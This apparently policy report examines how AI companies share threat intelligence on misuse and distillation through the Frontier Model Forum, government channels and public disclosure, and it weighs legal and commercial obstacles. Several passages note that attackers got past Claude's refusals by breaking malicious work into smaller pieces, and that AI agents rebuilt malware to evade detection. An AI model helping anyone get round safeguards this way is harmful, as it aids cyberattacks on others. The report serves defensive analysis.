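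| White House memo | Government intelligence on distillation | Promised in April 2026, partly delivered in public |
| Forum sharing with non-members | Not yet specified | Pilot planned |
| Exchange with cloud platforms and resellers | Signs of campaigns spread over several services | Recommended in September 2026 |
| Confidential reporting to the US government | Companies' reports of distillation | Proposed in a bill |

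The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers and their technical traces, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is voluntary and focuses on national security and public safety, especially cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An ordinary dating fraud might fall outside it, and Anthropic doesn't say which channel it used for that case.

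The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. They have also used it to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says that this has helped members make their models safer, but it does not say how many warnings were sent, accounts found or attacks stopped.

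By April the members were also sharing information about distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

In the White House memo, issued later that month, science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that the administration would share intelligence with American AI companies about distillation campaigns, including the tactics used, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes further commitments to tell the companies which actors were involved and to help them coordinate with one another. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly fulfilled part of these commitments by naming six Chinese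 companies and describing their methods, but a single advisory isn't evidence of a regular exchange of information.

In the advisory, the agencies urge model providers, cloud platforms and the resellers that offer many models through one connection to compare what they see. Each may have different evidence. The agencies say these resellers automatically hide information about their users, so the provider may see only that a request came from a reseller, while the reseller knows which customer sent it. A cloud company may see the same customer using a different model.

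Part of this exchange could happen through the Forum, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and also run large cloud services. Resellers would be harder to include because they don't belong to the Forum and they earn money from the customers they would be reporting.

The bill in the table, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would set up a voluntary and confidential way for AI companies to share information with the government. A House committee advanced it in April 2026. Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies already have some voluntary channels to the government, including one to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole would rather improve those channels than build new ones.

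Providers that report an incident to the government still need to warn other providers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as mostly one-way, from a company to an authority, after the event. Other providers benefit only if the authority passes the information on.

### Deciding what to publish

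A provider can keep threat information from the attacker by sharing it privately, if no recipient leaks it. Publishing it reaches many more defenders, but the attacker can read it too.

Anthropic shared the indicators from the 2025 espionage operation only privately, and Klein told CyberScoop that the company didn't want to give them to the general public. In September 2026, however, Anthropic published many indicators. For the dating apps, it listed web domains, a network address, the operators' main server, two app identifiers and ten brand names.

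A small company with no sharing agreement can search its records for these. A security researcher can also use them to check that the infrastructure exists, although that wouldn't confirm what anyone asked Claude to do. The brand names are useful to the people who paid to talk to the fake profiles, who wouldn't receive information shared only between companies.

Anthropic shared the publisher names only with Apple and Google, which could act on them. Making them public would have helped few other defenders and might have given the studio time to move its apps to new publishers.

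The studio could compare the published list with its own records. Any server on the list is no longer safe to use. Anthropic may never have found the servers missing from the list, but the studio can't rely on that, because Anthropic published only what it judged useful to the community.

Anthropic's explanations of how it connected the accounts may help attackers more than the indicators do, because people outside the original operation can use the explanations. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's operators put the same fixed prompt in every request, so other distillers can now vary theirs. It also mentions that two surveillance operations in China shared an exit point on a commercial private network, which gives other operators a reason to keep their connections separate.

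Anthropic also sometimes discloses weaknesses. It reported that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, but that the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces. Attackers probably learned little from this, since Anthropic had already explained in 2025 that GTG-1002 got past Claude in the same way. But the report let other providers know that the problem remained and that they should test for it.

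A report can also reveal how fast a provider reacts, as the dates in the November 2025 report did. In the dating app case, Anthropic gives the two weeks of activity it measured, but not when the studio began or when Anthropic first noticed it. This hides the time to detection from attackers, but it also prevents customers and other providers from judging how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic could instead publish the average time to detection over many cases, which would reveal much less to each attacker about their own case.

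### Obstacles to sharing

Technical indicators go out of date. Anthropic saw the operators' network address in April and published it in September, when they could already have abandoned it. Old indicators can also do harm, because other providers may block an address that now belongs to somebody else. Descriptions of malware can go out of date even faster. The Russian espionage group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so a description of one version may be useless within hours. Patterns of behaviour probably last longer, because an attacker has to change the operation and not just a file or a server.

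Conversations would be better evidence than indicators, but they contain other people's confidential information. When Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude, it exposed the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. If Anthropic had passed the transcripts to other AI companies, it would have exposed those people again. Providers can avoid most of this exposure by sharing only account patterns, addresses and the attackers' reusable prompts, but the recipient then has less evidence for checking the accusation.

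Providers that share warnings can also spread mistakes. Suppose one provider wrongly lists a university's network as malicious and four others block it without investigating. The students lose access to five services, and an appeal to one company won't restore the other four. A provider that receives a warning should therefore investigate the account before deciding whether to ban it.

Competition law is another obstacle, since the companies sharing information are rivals. In December 2024, US authorities withdrew their guidelines on how competitors may work together without replacing them, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out. A Just Security article cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about the law was limiting what AI companies told each other about distillation. The article argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, because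 courts would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition, but that cautious company lawyers will prevent it until the authorities confirm that it is lawful.

ICLE wants the authorities to declare it safe to share threat intelligence, and the Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind the Just Security article, has asked them for guidance on AI security. Both are campaigning for change, so they have reason to stress the problem. The companies began sharing through the Forum anyway, so the uncertainty has evidently not stopped them altogether. New federal guidance might not remove the uncertainty. State officials who enforce competition law are also paying close attention to information sharing between competitors, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

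A 2015 law protects American companies from some legal liability when they share cybersecurity information. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Just Security suggests using the renewal to explicitly protect sharing information about AI security, which implies that the present law doesn't clearly cover it. Meserole adds that companies need to know how export controls apply and whether information they volunteer to the government could become public.

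Even if the law were clear, companies would have commercial reasons not to share what they learn. A provider that shares a successful jailbreak reveals a weakness to its competitors. It also pays for the investigation, while companies that investigate little get the results free. Distillation may be an easier place to start, because companies see it as a common threat and can report fraudulent accounts without revealing much about their own models' flaws.

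Many providers don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, but its developer isn't a member. The Forum intends to begin its pilot with other leading AI companies, so small ones may have to wait.

Sharing threat information matters most when attackers move to providers with weaker safeguards. The developer of the covert platform for virologists made this move after Anthropic had shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. If those providers receive no warnings, better sharing among the others could push such work to places where nobody is looking for it.

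Sharing threat information with Chinese developers is especially difficult. Attackers use their models, so these developers could help stop someone working on a dangerous virus, for example. But several of them have been accused of distillation, and an American provider that explained how it links accounts would be showing a suspect how to avoid detection. The provider could share warnings about biological misuse and withhold everything about fraudulent accounts, but providers often use the same technical clues to detect both.

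### Does sharing speed up detection?

In theory, sharing could make detection much faster. Suppose three providers each host part of a campaign, and each would take 30 days on average to notice its own part. Suppose also that each provider's chance of noticing is the same every day and independent of the others. The first provider would notice after 10 days on average. If it warned the others at once, and they could find their parts immediately, each provider's average detection time would fall from 30 days to 10.

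The benefit depends on how quickly the warning arrives. If the first provider waits d days before warning the others, the average becomes

30 − 20e^(−d/30) days.

If the wait is ten days, as long as Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002, the average is about 16 days. If it is two months, roughly the time Anthropic took to publish its report on that operation, the average is about 27 days, hardly better than with no warning. A late public report may still help against the attacker's next campaign.

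These figures are close to the best case because they assume the warning always lets the other providers find the attacker. If the attacker uses different accounts, addresses and payment cards at each company, the indicators may match nothing.

There is much less evidence from practice. Neither the Forum's progress update nor Anthropic's September report compares detection times with and without sharing. The clearest example of outside information leading to a discovery is All Eyes on Wagner's tip about propaganda in the Central African Republic. But the tip didn't come from another AI company, and nobody knows how long Anthropic would have taken to find the operation without it.

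The Forum's members could collect better evidence with little effort. Each could record when a warning arrived, whether it had already noticed the activity, and how long the accounts had been active. Without naming any company or attacker, the Forum could then publish the share of warnings that led to a new discovery. This would still not show how long recipients would have taken to find the activity without a warning. To estimate that, a test team could run the same authorised campaign against several providers, give the indicators to a randomly chosen half, and compare how long each half took to find the campaign.
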